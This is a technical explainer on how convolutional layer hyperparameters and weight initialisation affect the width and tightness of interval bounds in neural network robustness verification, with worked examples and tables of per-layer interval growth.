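# How convolution hyperparameters affect interval bounds in neural network verification

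## What does a convolution do to an interval?

Neural network verification proves statements about a trained network for a whole set of inputs at once. The standard test case is an image classifier, which takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Changes too small for a person to notice can alter that answer, and researchers call an image changed in this way an adversarial example. A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given image.

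Many image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. The designer of such a layer chooses its hyperparameters before training: the size of the kernel, the number of channels, the length of each step (the stride) and the width of the border of zeros around the image (the padding). These choices affect how much a verifier can prove and how long it takes. The verifiers that need the least computation keep one interval for every number the network computes, so we start with what one convolution does to one interval.

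### The verification problem

Write f(x) for the vector of scores that a classifier assigns to an image x. Take an image x₀ with correct label y, and let every pixel value move up or down by at most ε, each independently of the others. The permitted images are those with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ∞-norm is the largest change in any single pixel value. Geometrically they form a box with centre x₀ and sides of length 2ε. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every x in the box and every class i other than y,

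f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0.

The left-hand side is the margin of the correct class over class i. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses ε = 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 2/255 is two brightness steps of an ordinary 8-bit image.

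There are too many permitted images to test one at a time. For one handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter, *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) counts more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images. A targeted search for a misclassified image works better, but it can miss one that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an example with a small convolutional network and another handwritten 8, at ε = 0.1. A gradient-based attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no misclassified image, but an exhaustive search found a permitted image that the network classified as a 2.

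Computing the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so an exact method's running time can grow very quickly with network size in the worst case. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the true margin is too, which proves that the network is robust. If the bound is negative, the network may or may not be robust.

### Soundness and boxes

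A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Soundness comes first in practice. At the field's annual competition, a tool gets ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

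Sound but incomplete verifiers usually use abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. The set of values a network can take at some layer is generally a complicated shape, so the verifier replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it. It also replaces each operation of the network with an operation on shapes, called an abstract transformer. A transformer is sound if its output shape contains every value that the real operation can produce from the input shape (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Composing sound transformers preserves this containment, so if the transformer for each layer is sound, the analysis of the whole network is too.

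The simplest useful shape is a box, which has one interval per neuron and does not record how the neurons' values vary together. Replacing a set with a box immediately loses some precision. Gehr and colleagues, who brought abstract interpretation to convolutional networks, give the example of the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them, [0, 2] × [1, 3], contains nine points with integer coordinates instead of the original four.

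The proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results, and the rounded result depends on the order of the operations. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the real-valued network correctly and still miss what the deployed one computes, and they build networks that exploit this difference. A milder form of the problem occurs in the competition, where Ladner and colleagues did not penalise counterexamples that missed the output condition by up to 10⁻⁴ in the reference software. The interval formulas in this field, including all those that follow, describe the real-valued network.

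### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is abstract interpretation with boxes. It computes the lower and upper bounds of each layer from those of the previous layer, up to the scores. For the networks considered here, it needs only two rules.

An affine layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants called biases. Describe each incoming interval by its centre c and its radius r, half the distance between the two bounds. Output i is the sum of the terms W_ij·x_j plus a bias. When input j moves by at most r_j, its term moves by at most |W_ij|·r_j. To push the output as high as possible, one moves the inputs with positive weights up and those with negative weights down. Nothing prevents all these moves from happening together, because inside a box every input is free to vary on its own. The contributions therefore add up, and the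 outgoing box has

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The biases shift the interval and have no effect on its radius. When every input has the same radius ε, the radius of an output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its row, which is the closed form that *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) gives for a single layer.

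The ReLU function, which replaces a number z by max(0, z), usually follows an affine layer. ReLU never decreases as z increases, so applying it to the endpoints of [l, u] gives the new interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. An interval above zero stays unchanged, and one below zero shrinks to the single point 0. If zero falls strictly inside the interval, the result is [0, u], and the neuron is called unstable because the bounds do not determine whether the ReLU is on or off. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same definition. ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it, so only the affine layers in such a network can widen intervals.

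These rules come from Gowal and colleagues, who say the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Needing so little computation is a large part of why people care about such a crude method. Training methods that aim for provable robustness have to compute bounds repeatedly, and the best of them still rely on IBP. Kaulen and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, given how loose IBP's bounds are.

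### A convolution is an affine layer

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, define a convolution by what happens at one position. The kernel lies over a patch of the input, each weight multiplies the value beneath it, and the sum of the products is one output value. The kernel then moves on. For square images and kernels, five numbers describe the layer:

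- The kernel size k: the kernel covers k × k positions.
- The input channel count c_in: the number of feature maps, or stacked grids of values, that the layer reads. A colour image has three. The kernel has separate weights for each map, and the results are summed.
- The output channel count c_out: the number of feature maps that the layer produces. Each has its own set of weights, called a filter, with k²·c_in weights in it.
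- The stride s: the distance between consecutive positions of the kernel.
- The padding p: the number of rows or columns of zeros added on each side of the input.

If the input measures i × i, the output measures o × o with

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and padding 1 turns a 5×5 input into a 3×3 output, since (5 + 2 − 3)/2 + 1 = 3. A 6×6 input also gives 3×3, because the last possible half-step does not count. Without padding, images shrink from layer to layer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 kernels that reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200, which cuts away about 30% of it, all at the edges. Padding prevents that, and strides serve the opposite purpose of shrinking an image quickly.

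Every output of a convolution is a weighted sum of inputs plus a bias, so the layer is affine and the IBP rule applies unchanged. A convolution differs from other affine layers in its matrix, which is sparse because each output depends only on the patch under the kernel, and repetitive because the kernel does not change as it moves. Gehr and colleagues write out the matrix for a 4×4 input and a 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 0, −1 and 2. The output is 3×3, so the matrix has nine rows, one per output value, and sixteen columns, one per input value. Each row contains the same four weights in a different place, with zeros everywhere else.

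A verifier can apply IBP without building that matrix. Multiplying the radii by |W| is equivalent to convolving them with a kernel whose weights are the absolute values of the original kernel's weights. The verifier convolves the centres with the original kernel and the radii with the absolute-value kernel, using the same stride and padding for both.

### The absolute-weight-sum rule

Because all the rows contain the same weights, their absolute sums agree as well. In the matrix just described every row gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4, so if every pixel has radius r, every output has radius 4r. The general rule for one convolutional layer is this: when all inputs have the same radius r, an output whose patch lies wholly inside the image has

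radius = r · Σ|w|,

where the sum runs over all k²·c_in weights of its filter. The position of the patch makes no difference, and neither does the content of the image.

The same fact appears in work on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change. *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets* (2022) proves that the ∞-norm of a one-channel convolution's matrix (the largest sum of absolute values in any row) equals the sum of the absolute kernel weights. The theorem assumes that the kernel size is odd and no larger than the image, so the kernel fits inside the image in at least one position. For several channels, *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) builds the full matrix from one block per pair of input and output channels, and the absolute sums of the blocks in a row are added together.

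In the first layer, every pixel has the same radius ε, unless the verifier clips the box to the range of valid pixel values. In deeper layers, the radii can differ because ReLU leaves some intervals unchanged and shrinks others. The output radius is then the weighted sum of the input radii, Σ|w_j|·r_j, which depends on the image.

For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, −2, 1) measures how far the middle of three neighbouring values departs from the two beside it. Applied with no bias, no padding and stride 1 to a row of five pixels, each with brightness 0.5 and radius 0.1, it gives three outputs. Each output has centre 0.5 − 2·0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.1 · (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.4, so its interval is [−0.4, 0.4]. Pixels of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 reach the upper bound, since 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.4. After a ReLU the interval becomes [0, 0.4], and all three neurons are unstable.

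The factor of 4 comes from letting the pixels vary independently. If brighter lighting raised all three pixels by the same amount, the output would stay the same, because the weights 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero. IBP uses the absolute values of the weights, which cannot cancel.

### What each hyperparameter does in one layer

The kernel size k and the number of input channels c_in set the number of terms in the sum. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives this number, the layer's fan-in, as k²·c_in. Going from a 3×3 to a 5×5 kernel on a colour image raises the fan-in from 27 to 75. If the old weights stay the same and the new ones are not zero, the output radius grows. In the one-dimensional example, a second input channel with the same radius and the same three weights would double the output radius to 0.8.

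A larger kernel has more weights, but the sum of their absolute values need not be larger. An averaging kernel of size three has weights of 1/3, and one of size five has weights of 1/5. In both cases the absolute weights sum to 1, so a radius of 0.1 stays 0.1. The kernel (1, −2, 1) also has size three, but its absolute weights sum to 4, so it quadruples the radius. Kernel size affects the radius only through the weights, so predicting how fast intervals widen over many layers requires an assumption about how weights shrink as fan-in grows.

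Increasing the output channel count does not change the radius of existing outputs. Adding an averaging filter to the layer with (1, −2, 1) would produce three more outputs of radius 0.1 beside the three of radius 0.4. The channel count first affects interval widths in the next layer, where c_out becomes c_in. The smallest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues train begins with a layer of 16 filters of size 4×4, followed by a layer of 32 filters of the same size. On colour images, the first layer has a fan-in of 4·4·3 = 48, and the second has a fan-in of 4·4·16 = 256, where 16 is the first layer's output channel count.

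Stride determines which outputs are computed. Dumoulin and Visin point out that moving the kernel two steps at a time gives the same result as moving it one step at a time and keeping every other output. With stride 2, the row of five pixels yields two outputs instead of three, each still with radius 0.4.

Padding matters only at the border, where the added zeros are constants with radius 0 and contribute nothing to the sum. In the matrix form that *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes, a row whose patch overlaps the padding contains only some of the kernel's weights. With one zero on each side, the row of five pixels gives five outputs. The two at the ends lose a weight of 1, so each has radius 0.3.

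### Wide is not the same as loose

With an input radius of 0.1, the layer can produce both 0.4 and −0.4, so any interval narrower than [−0.4, 0.4] would be wrong. For any single affine layer, each bound IBP computes is an output value the layer reaches at some corner of the input box. The optimal box is the smallest set of intervals, one per output, that contains every output the network can reach. IBP therefore computes the optimal box for any single affine layer, convolutional or not, acting on a box.

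The presentation *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* lists interval analysis as approximate on affine layers and exact on ReLU. This is consistent with each output's interval being exact on its own, because the box formed by the intervals also contains combinations of outputs that never occur together. In the example, the first output reaches 0.4 only when the second pixel is 0.4 and the third is 0.6. The second output is the second pixel minus twice the third plus the fourth, so it can then be at most 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2. The box nevertheless contains the point where both outputs equal 0.4.

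The bounds become loose when a later layer combines the two outputs. Suppose the next layer adds them, with no ReLU in between. IBP adds their radii and gets 0.8, but the sum equals x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ in terms of the pixels, which has a radius of 0.4. IBP therefore gives twice the true radius after two layers, even though it bounds each layer exactly on its own. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives a more extreme example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval method returns [−1, 1].

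*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) turns this comparison into a measure called tightness, which is the radius of the optimal box divided by the radius that IBP computes. Tightness equals 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 as IBP's box grows relative to the optimal one. The single convolution above has tightness 1, the sum of its two outputs has tightness 0.5, and x + (−x) has tightness 0. Tightness is different from interval width, which is the upper bound minus the lower bound. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten makes its output intervals ten times as wide, but in a purely linear network the tightness does not change, because the optimal box grows by the same factor.

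The field's terminology is confusing here. Shi and colleagues use "tightness" to mean the interval width itself, and Kaulen and colleagues call the radius an "edge length", although the edge of the box is twice the radius.

The practical effect of a hyperparameter depends on which of the two quantities it changes. Suppose the computed interval for a margin extends below zero. If its tightness is 1, some permitted image brings the margin down that far, so the network is not robust. If its tightness is low, the network may be robust even though the verifier can't prove it. Mao and colleagues give an example of this with a small network whose two inputs each range over [−1, 1]. The score of the wrong class minus that of the right one never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP computes an upper bound of 0.6 and the proof fails.

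## How fast do intervals widen as kernels and channel counts grow?

A layer multiplies the radius by the sum of its absolute weights, so how fast intervals widen across a network depends on the size of the weights. This rate is easy to calculate for an untrained network because its weights are drawn at random from a distribution the designer chose. Shi and colleagues calculated how much the average interval widens per layer in such a network. Their formula includes the fan-in, which depends on the kernel size and the input channel count.

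### Deriving the difference gain

Let Δᵢ be the interval width of a neuron in layer i before its ReLU, and δᵢ the width after it. A neuron in layer i takes n = k²·c_in ReLU outputs from layer i − 1 as input. Under the IBP rule, Δᵢ is the sum of the interval widths of these n inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

Now average over the random weights. The program draws each layer's weights independently of the others, so the weights of layer i have nothing to do with the intervals that reach it, and the average of each product is the product of the averages. All n terms have the same average, which gives

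E(Δᵢ) = n · E|W| · E(δᵢ₋₁),

where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

The ReLU halves the expected interval width if the centres c and −c are equally likely at every width. Consider two intervals of width Δ, one centred at c and the other at −c. If both contain zero, the ReLU leaves only the parts above zero, whose lengths add up to (c + Δ/2) + (−c + Δ/2) = Δ. Otherwise, one interval lies above zero and keeps its full width Δ, while the other lies below zero and is reduced to zero width. In both cases the combined width falls from 2Δ to Δ, so E(δᵢ) = ½·E(Δᵢ), where Δᵢ and δᵢ are the widths before and after the ReLU.

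That symmetry is a safe assumption for fresh random weights. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's weights changes the centre from c to −c but doesn't change the absolute weights, so the interval width stays the same. If the weight distribution is symmetric about zero, the flipped weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. The biases must also be zero or symmetric about zero. PyTorch's *Conv2d* documentation gives a symmetric range for both weights and biases.

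Putting the two steps together gives the quantity that Shi and colleagues call the difference gain, the factor by which the expected interval width grows from one layer to the next:

E(Δᵢ) / E(Δᵢ₋₁) = (n/2) · E|W|.

The first layer is an exception because its inputs are pixels, which have not passed through a ReLU. The factor of 1/2 therefore drops out, and the true factor there is n·E|W|. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) makes the same exception in its calculation of how signals grow.

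Their calculation is also the origin of the most common way to choose the weights of a ReLU network, Kaiming initialisation. It draws weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = √(2/n), which keeps the typical size of the signals constant from layer to layer. The average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is σ·√(2/π), so the difference gain becomes

(n/2) · √(2/n) · √(2/π) = √(n/π) = k · √(c_in/π).

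Under Kaiming initialisation, the gain is proportional to the kernel size and to the square root of the input channel count. Going from 3×3 to 5×5 multiplies the gain by 5/3. Doubling the input channels multiplies it by about 1.41, and quadrupling them has the same effect as doubling the kernel size. These factors compound across layers, so doubling the input channel count of five successive layers makes the intervals at the end about 5.7 times as wide.

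### The gains in a seven-layer network

Shi and colleagues give the difference gain, averaged over 100 random draws, of several initialisation methods for the four fan-ins of CNN-7, a seven-layer network common in this field.

| Initialisation | Formula | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | √n / 4 | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | √(n/2π) | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
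| Kaiming, uniform | √(6n) / 4 | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | √(n/π) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Orthogonal | none given | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| IBP initialisation | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, followed by a hidden fully connected layer and an output layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) lists a network with the same sequence of filters, in which every kernel is 3×3 and the third layer has stride 2. This architecture accounts for all four columns. The first layer takes a colour image as input, so its fan-in is 3·3·3 = 27. The second and third layers each take 64 channels (fan-in 576), and the fourth and fifth each take 128 (fan-in 1,152). The hidden fully connected layer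 has a fan-in of 32,768 because each neuron takes all 128 feature maps of 16×16 values as input. The largest gain in this network therefore comes from the hidden fully connected layer, although the preceding convolutions determine how many inputs it has.

Interval widths grow quickly because the gains multiply from layer to layer. With uniform Xavier weights, and with the first layer's gain doubled as explained above, the average interval at the hidden fully connected layer is about 300,000 times as wide as a pixel's. With Gaussian Kaiming weights, the factor is about 40 million. At ε = 8/255, a pixel's interval is 0.063 wide, so even the Xavier factor gives an average width of about 19,000. Shi and colleagues describe such bounds as exploded and consider bounds stable when the gain is close to 1.

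The "Xavier, uniform" row matches the default in PyTorch, which draws weights between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their average absolute value is 1/(2√n), so the gain is √n/4. For uniform Kaiming weights, Shi and colleagues print the formula √(3n)/4, but it does not fit their own numbers. The standard range for this method, ±√(6/n), gives √(6n)/4, which fits those numbers.

Orthogonal initialisation uses a matrix with perpendicular rows of equal length, and its gains are almost identical to those of Gaussian Xavier weights. Even a rotation, which changes no distances, can widen intervals. Morawiecki and colleagues illustrate this by rotating a square by 45 degrees and drawing the smallest upright box around the result, which has sides √2 times as long as the original square's. Each row of the rotation matrix has two entries of size 0.71, whose squares sum to 1, so lengths are preserved. IBP computes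 interval widths from the absolute values of the entries, which sum to 1.41.

### One 5×5 layer or two 3×3 layers

Kernel size can be traded for depth. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out that two consecutive 3×3 layers, with stride 1 and no pooling between them, cover the same 5×5 input region as a single 5×5 layer. They preferred the two 3×3 layers, which have fewer weights (18 per input-output channel pair, against 25) and an extra ReLU. Replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a 5×5 layer raised the error on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by 7%.

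One 5×5 layer keeps intervals narrower than two stacked 3×3 layers do. The following figures are calculated from the difference-gain formula, not taken from a published measurement. With 64 channels throughout and Gaussian Kaiming weights, the 5×5 layer has fan-in 25·64 = 1,600 and a gain of √(1,600/π) ≈ 22.6. Each 3×3 layer has fan-in 576 and a gain of 13.54, so the pair has a gain of 13.54² ≈ 183 and widens the average interval about eight times as much as the single layer. With PyTorch's default weights, the gain is 10 for the single layer and 36 for the pair.

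Most of the difference comes from the channels, because a signal in the pair passes through two sums over 64 channels instead of one. For c channels, the ratio of the pair's gain to the single layer's is 1.8·√(c/π), which is about 1 for one channel and about 16 for 256. Replacing one 7×7 layer with three 3×3 layers, the other exchange that Simonyan and Zisserman discuss, raises the gain even more, from 31.6 to about 2,480 at 64 channels.

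The calculation shows that smaller kernels give narrower intervals only when the number of layers is fixed. Covering the same region of the image with smaller kernels takes more layers, and each layer multiplies the interval width. This doesn't mean that large kernels make a network easier to verify, because the two designs compute different functions. Part of the factor of 183 is also lost precision, since the second layer treats its inputs as independent when their patches overlap.

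### Why smaller weights do not solve the problem

The formula suggests an obvious remedy, which is to start with smaller weights. Shi and colleagues do this with their IBP initialisation. They set the difference gain to 1 and solve for the standard deviation of a Gaussian:

(n/2) · σ · √(2/π) = 1, so σ = √(2π)/n.

The average absolute weight is then 2/n, so the absolute weights of a filter sum to 2 on average, regardless of its kernel size and channel count. The filter therefore doubles the interval width on average and the ReLU halves it, which keeps the width constant. In residual networks, where a layer's output is added to its input, the two interval widths also add, which doubles the total. This doubling does not depend on the fan-in, and halving the weights after each such connection cancels it.

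The trouble is that small weights shrink everything else as well. He and colleagues show that the variance of the signals, meaning the values neurons take on an unperturbed image, changes by a factor of (n/2)·σ² per layer, so their standard deviation changes by σ·√(n/2). The interval width changes by n·σ/√(2π). Dividing the second by the first gives

(n·σ/√(2π)) / (σ·√(n/2)) = √(n/π),

and σ has cancelled. Relative to the signals, the intervals widen by √(n/π) per layer whatever the scale of the Gaussian weights. The table below works this out for a 3×3 layer that reads 64 channels. The value 0.01 is a fixed setting that He and colleagues describe as common in earlier networks.

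| Gaussian weights, n = 576 | σ | Change in interval width | Change in signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 0.0589 | × 13.54 | × 1.00 | 13.54 |
| Xavier | 0.0417 | × 9.57 | × 0.71 | 13.54 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.0100 | × 2.30 | × 0.17 | 13.54 |
| IBP initialisation | 0.0044 | × 1.00 | × 0.07 | 13.54 |

The shape of the distribution matters a little (uniform weights give 14.70 instead of 13.54), but its scale does not matter at all.

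The ratio matters most because a verifier compares the interval of a margin with zero. If the biases are zero, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant scales the margin and its interval equally, so it doesn't change which proofs succeed.

In CNN-7 at ε = 8/255, assuming pixel values with a root mean square of 0.5, the average interval after the first convolution is about half as wide as the standard deviation of the signal. It is 7 times as wide after the second convolution, 95 times after the third, and about 35,000 times after the fifth. By then the intervals carry practically no information about the image, with either Kaiming or IBP initialisation.

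The factor of √n is the gap between the worst case and the typical case. In the worst case, every input pushes the output in the same direction and the sum of their contributions grows in proportion to n, while for typical values many contributions cancel and the sum grows only like √n. *BernBRS* (2026) makes this precise for a single affine neuron with d inputs spread uniformly over a box. The output's interval width is between √12 and √(12d) times its standard deviation, with the minimum when only one input affects the output and the maximum when all inputs contribute equally. With Gaussian weights and inputs of equal interval width, the ratio is about 2.76·√d, not far below the maximum of about 3.46·√d.

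For d = 1,024, the middle 9% of the interval then contains the outputs of all but about 6 in 100,000 points in the box. IBP still has to include the remaining 91%, because an attacker can choose a corner of the box whose output lies at either end of the interval.

IBP initialisation can still be useful because training starts from bounds of a manageable size, but it also shrinks the signal (last row of the table). Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it harms early training, when ε is still small. The initialisation did not reliably help without their other changes. They rely on batch normalisation to restore the signal.

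Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance during training, then multiplies it by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, so the scaling is multiplication by γ/√(v + e), where v is the stored variance and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) explain in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. One can merge this factor into the preceding convolution's weights, which multiplies the filter's absolute weight sum in IBP by the factor's absolute value.

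So batch normalisation is another rescaling and doesn't change the ratio of interval width to signal size. It also works against IBP initialisation. If a layer's signals have shrunk to 0.07 of their former size, restoring them to standard size widens the intervals by a factor of 13.54, exactly the growth that the small weights had prevented. Shi and colleagues note this widening but find that IBP initialisation still has some benefit. They measured the logarithm of the ratio between the last layer's interval width and the input's in a CNN-7 with batch normalisation after every layer. In the first epoch (one pass through the training images), it was 16.29 with ordinary initialisation and 11.56 with IBP initialisation. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio was about 110 times larger with ordinary initialisation. By the last epoch they list, the values were 11.90 and 11.24. These networks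 were already being trained, so their weights were no longer independent random draws and the formulas above apply only loosely.

### Grouped and depthwise convolutions

If rescaling the weights does not help, the remaining option is to reduce the fan-in. Dividing the channels into groups does this without changing the kernel size or the channel counts. In an ordinary convolution, every filter uses every input channel. With two groups, as the PyTorch documentation describes it, the layer works like two smaller convolutions side by side, each of which uses half of the input channels and produces half of the output channels. With g groups, the fan-in is k²·c_in/g, and g must divide both channel counts. The extreme case is the depthwise convolution, where g = c_in, so each filter uses a single channel and the fan-in is k².

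Under Gaussian Kaiming weights, the difference gain falls by a factor of √g, where g is the number of groups. For a 3×3 layer with 64 input channels, it is 13.54 with one group, 6.77 with four, and 1.69 for a depthwise convolution. PyTorch's default weight range widens as fan-in shrinks, so individual weights can be larger (up to 1/3 in the depthwise layer instead of 1/24), but the gain still drops from 6.00 to 0.75. Depthwise layers also nearly eliminate the extra gain from stacking small kernels instead of using one larger kernel. Two depthwise 3×3 layers have a combined Kaiming gain of 2.86, and one depthwise 5×5 layer has a gain of 2.82.

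A depthwise layer never combines information from different channels. To combine it, the designer can add a 1×1 convolution, which reads one position across all 64 channels and has a gain of √(64/π) ≈ 4.51. With a ReLU after each layer, the depthwise and 1×1 layers together have a gain of about 7.6, a little over half the 13.54 of the ordinary 3×3 convolution they replace. Mixing the channels therefore removes most of the depthwise layer's apparent reduction in gain.

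### What changes after training

All of these gains are for random weights. In a trained network, the exact rule for a single layer applies again, so each filter multiplies the interval width by the sum of its absolute weights. The fan-in n limits this sum but no longer determines it. If the squares of a filter's weights sum to 1, the sum of their absolute values ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all the weights have the same size. This upper limit is 24 for a 3×3 filter on 64 channels and 40 for a 5×5 filter. A trained filter with most of its weight in a few places can stay far below the limit, even if its kernel is large.

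The absolute weight sums of a trained network are easy to calculate. Multiplying the largest sum from each layer gives an upper limit on interval growth that holds for every image. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* describes a training method that caps the largest sum in each layer. The method is meant to improve accuracy on new data, but the cap also directly limits the growth of IBP's intervals, regardless of kernel size or channel count.

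Training also breaks the symmetry behind the factor of one half. IBP training strongly favours neurons whose whole interval lies below zero, because the ReLU reduces such an interval to a point. In a CNN-7 that Shi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, about 91% of the neurons had intervals entirely below zero and only 7% had intervals entirely above it. With batch normalisation, the shares were 76% and 21%. The ReLUs therefore reduced most neurons' intervals to a point in both networks, whereas in the formula for random weights, half of the interval width survives on average.

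Morawiecki and colleagues tracked the hidden layers' intervals during training at ε = 8/255. Ordinary IBP training kept them stable even though its loss depends only on the final scores. When they added the squared interval widths of all layers to the loss, the squared widths of the hidden intervals fell by a few orders of magnitude. Training was also faster and more stable, but the final error rates were mostly comparable. This is less surprising given the ratio above, because a network can reduce such a penalty partly by shrinking all its signals. Shi and colleagues warn of this problem with their own penalty on interval widths, and it is one reason they put batch normalisation after every layer.

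## When is a wide interval also a loose one?

The difference gain measures how fast intervals widen, but not how much of that widening is lost precision. IBP bounds any single affine layer exactly, so a linear network loses precision only when layers are composed. We can find this loss by tracing the paths from a single input to a single output.

### Two paths from one pixel

When the earlier kernel (1, −2, 1) is followed by a layer that adds neighbouring outputs, with kernel (1, 1), each final output depends on four pixels. The outer two pixels each reach it along one path, and the inner two each reach it along two, because both of the hidden values being added depend on them. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

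| Pixel | Path weights | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 and 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 8 |

Multiplying the totals by the pixels' radius of 0.1 gives an optimal radius of 0.4 and an IBP radius of 0.8. IBP computes its bound as if the second pixel could be dark on one path and bright on the other at the same time.

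Replacing (1, 1) with (1, −1) makes the last layer subtract neighbouring outputs. The absolute weights have not changed, so IBP again computes a radius of 0.8. But the output is now x₁ − 3x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄, whose true radius is also 0.8. The second pixel's path weights, −2 and −1, have the same sign and so cannot cancel. The IBP radius is therefore exact for this network, but twice the true radius for the previous one. Putting a ReLU between the layers narrows both intervals, but the tightness stays at 0.5 for the first network and 1 for the second.

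This loss has two common names. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls it the "dependency problem" and illustrates it with a small network whose output lies between 6 and 16. Plain interval propagation gives an upper bound of 22, which would require one hidden neuron to output 27 while the other outputs 5, but no input produces both values. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues call it the "wrapping effect" in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024). That term comes from the numerical study of dynamical systems, where a program wraps the set of possible states in a new box after every time step.

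### The condition for exact bounds

Mao and colleagues develop the theory for deep linear networks, which are stacks of affine layers with no ReLU in between. Such a network computes a single matrix product, so both radii have a closed form. If every layer k has weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and the inputs have radii ε, then

optimal radius = |W⁽ᴸ⁾ ··· W⁽¹⁾| ε and IBP radius = |W⁽ᴸ⁾| ··· |W⁽¹⁾| ε.

The two formulas differ only in whether we take absolute values after or before multiplying the matrices. Each entry of the product matrix is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, so the formulas generalize the two columns of the table above.

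IBP is therefore exact for every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, no two paths between them have weights of opposite sign. Networks without negative weights always satisfy this condition, but networks with negative weights can also satisfy it, as the kernels (1, −2, 1) and (1, −1) show.

The condition leaves little freedom in choosing the signs of the overall matrix. In a two-layer network, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden neuron. Each of the four weights involved occurs in two of these paths, so the product of the four path weights is a square and therefore positive. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the overall connection it belongs to. The product of the four overall signs is then also positive, so any three of them determine the fourth. Mao and colleagues conclude that when the overall matrix has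 d rows and d columns and no zeros, one can freely choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. Every row must have either the same signs as the first row or exactly the opposite signs. In a linear classifier with three or more classes, at least two of the scores would then rise and fall with exactly the same pixels.

For convolutions the condition takes a simple form, which follows from the theorem but is not itself a published result. With one channel, stride 1 and no zero weights, neighbouring weights must either all agree in sign or all alternate, and both kernels must follow the same pattern. This is because moving one step right in one kernel and one step left in the other leads back to the same pixel. For example, (1, −2, 1) meets the condition when paired with (1, −1) but not with (1, 1). In two dimensions the rule applies separately along rows and columns,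 and for a pair of 3×3 kernels it permits 16 of the 262,144 combinations of signs. Even an ordinary image-processing step such as averaging three neighbours and then taking the difference between adjacent results violates the rule, with a tightness of only 1/3.

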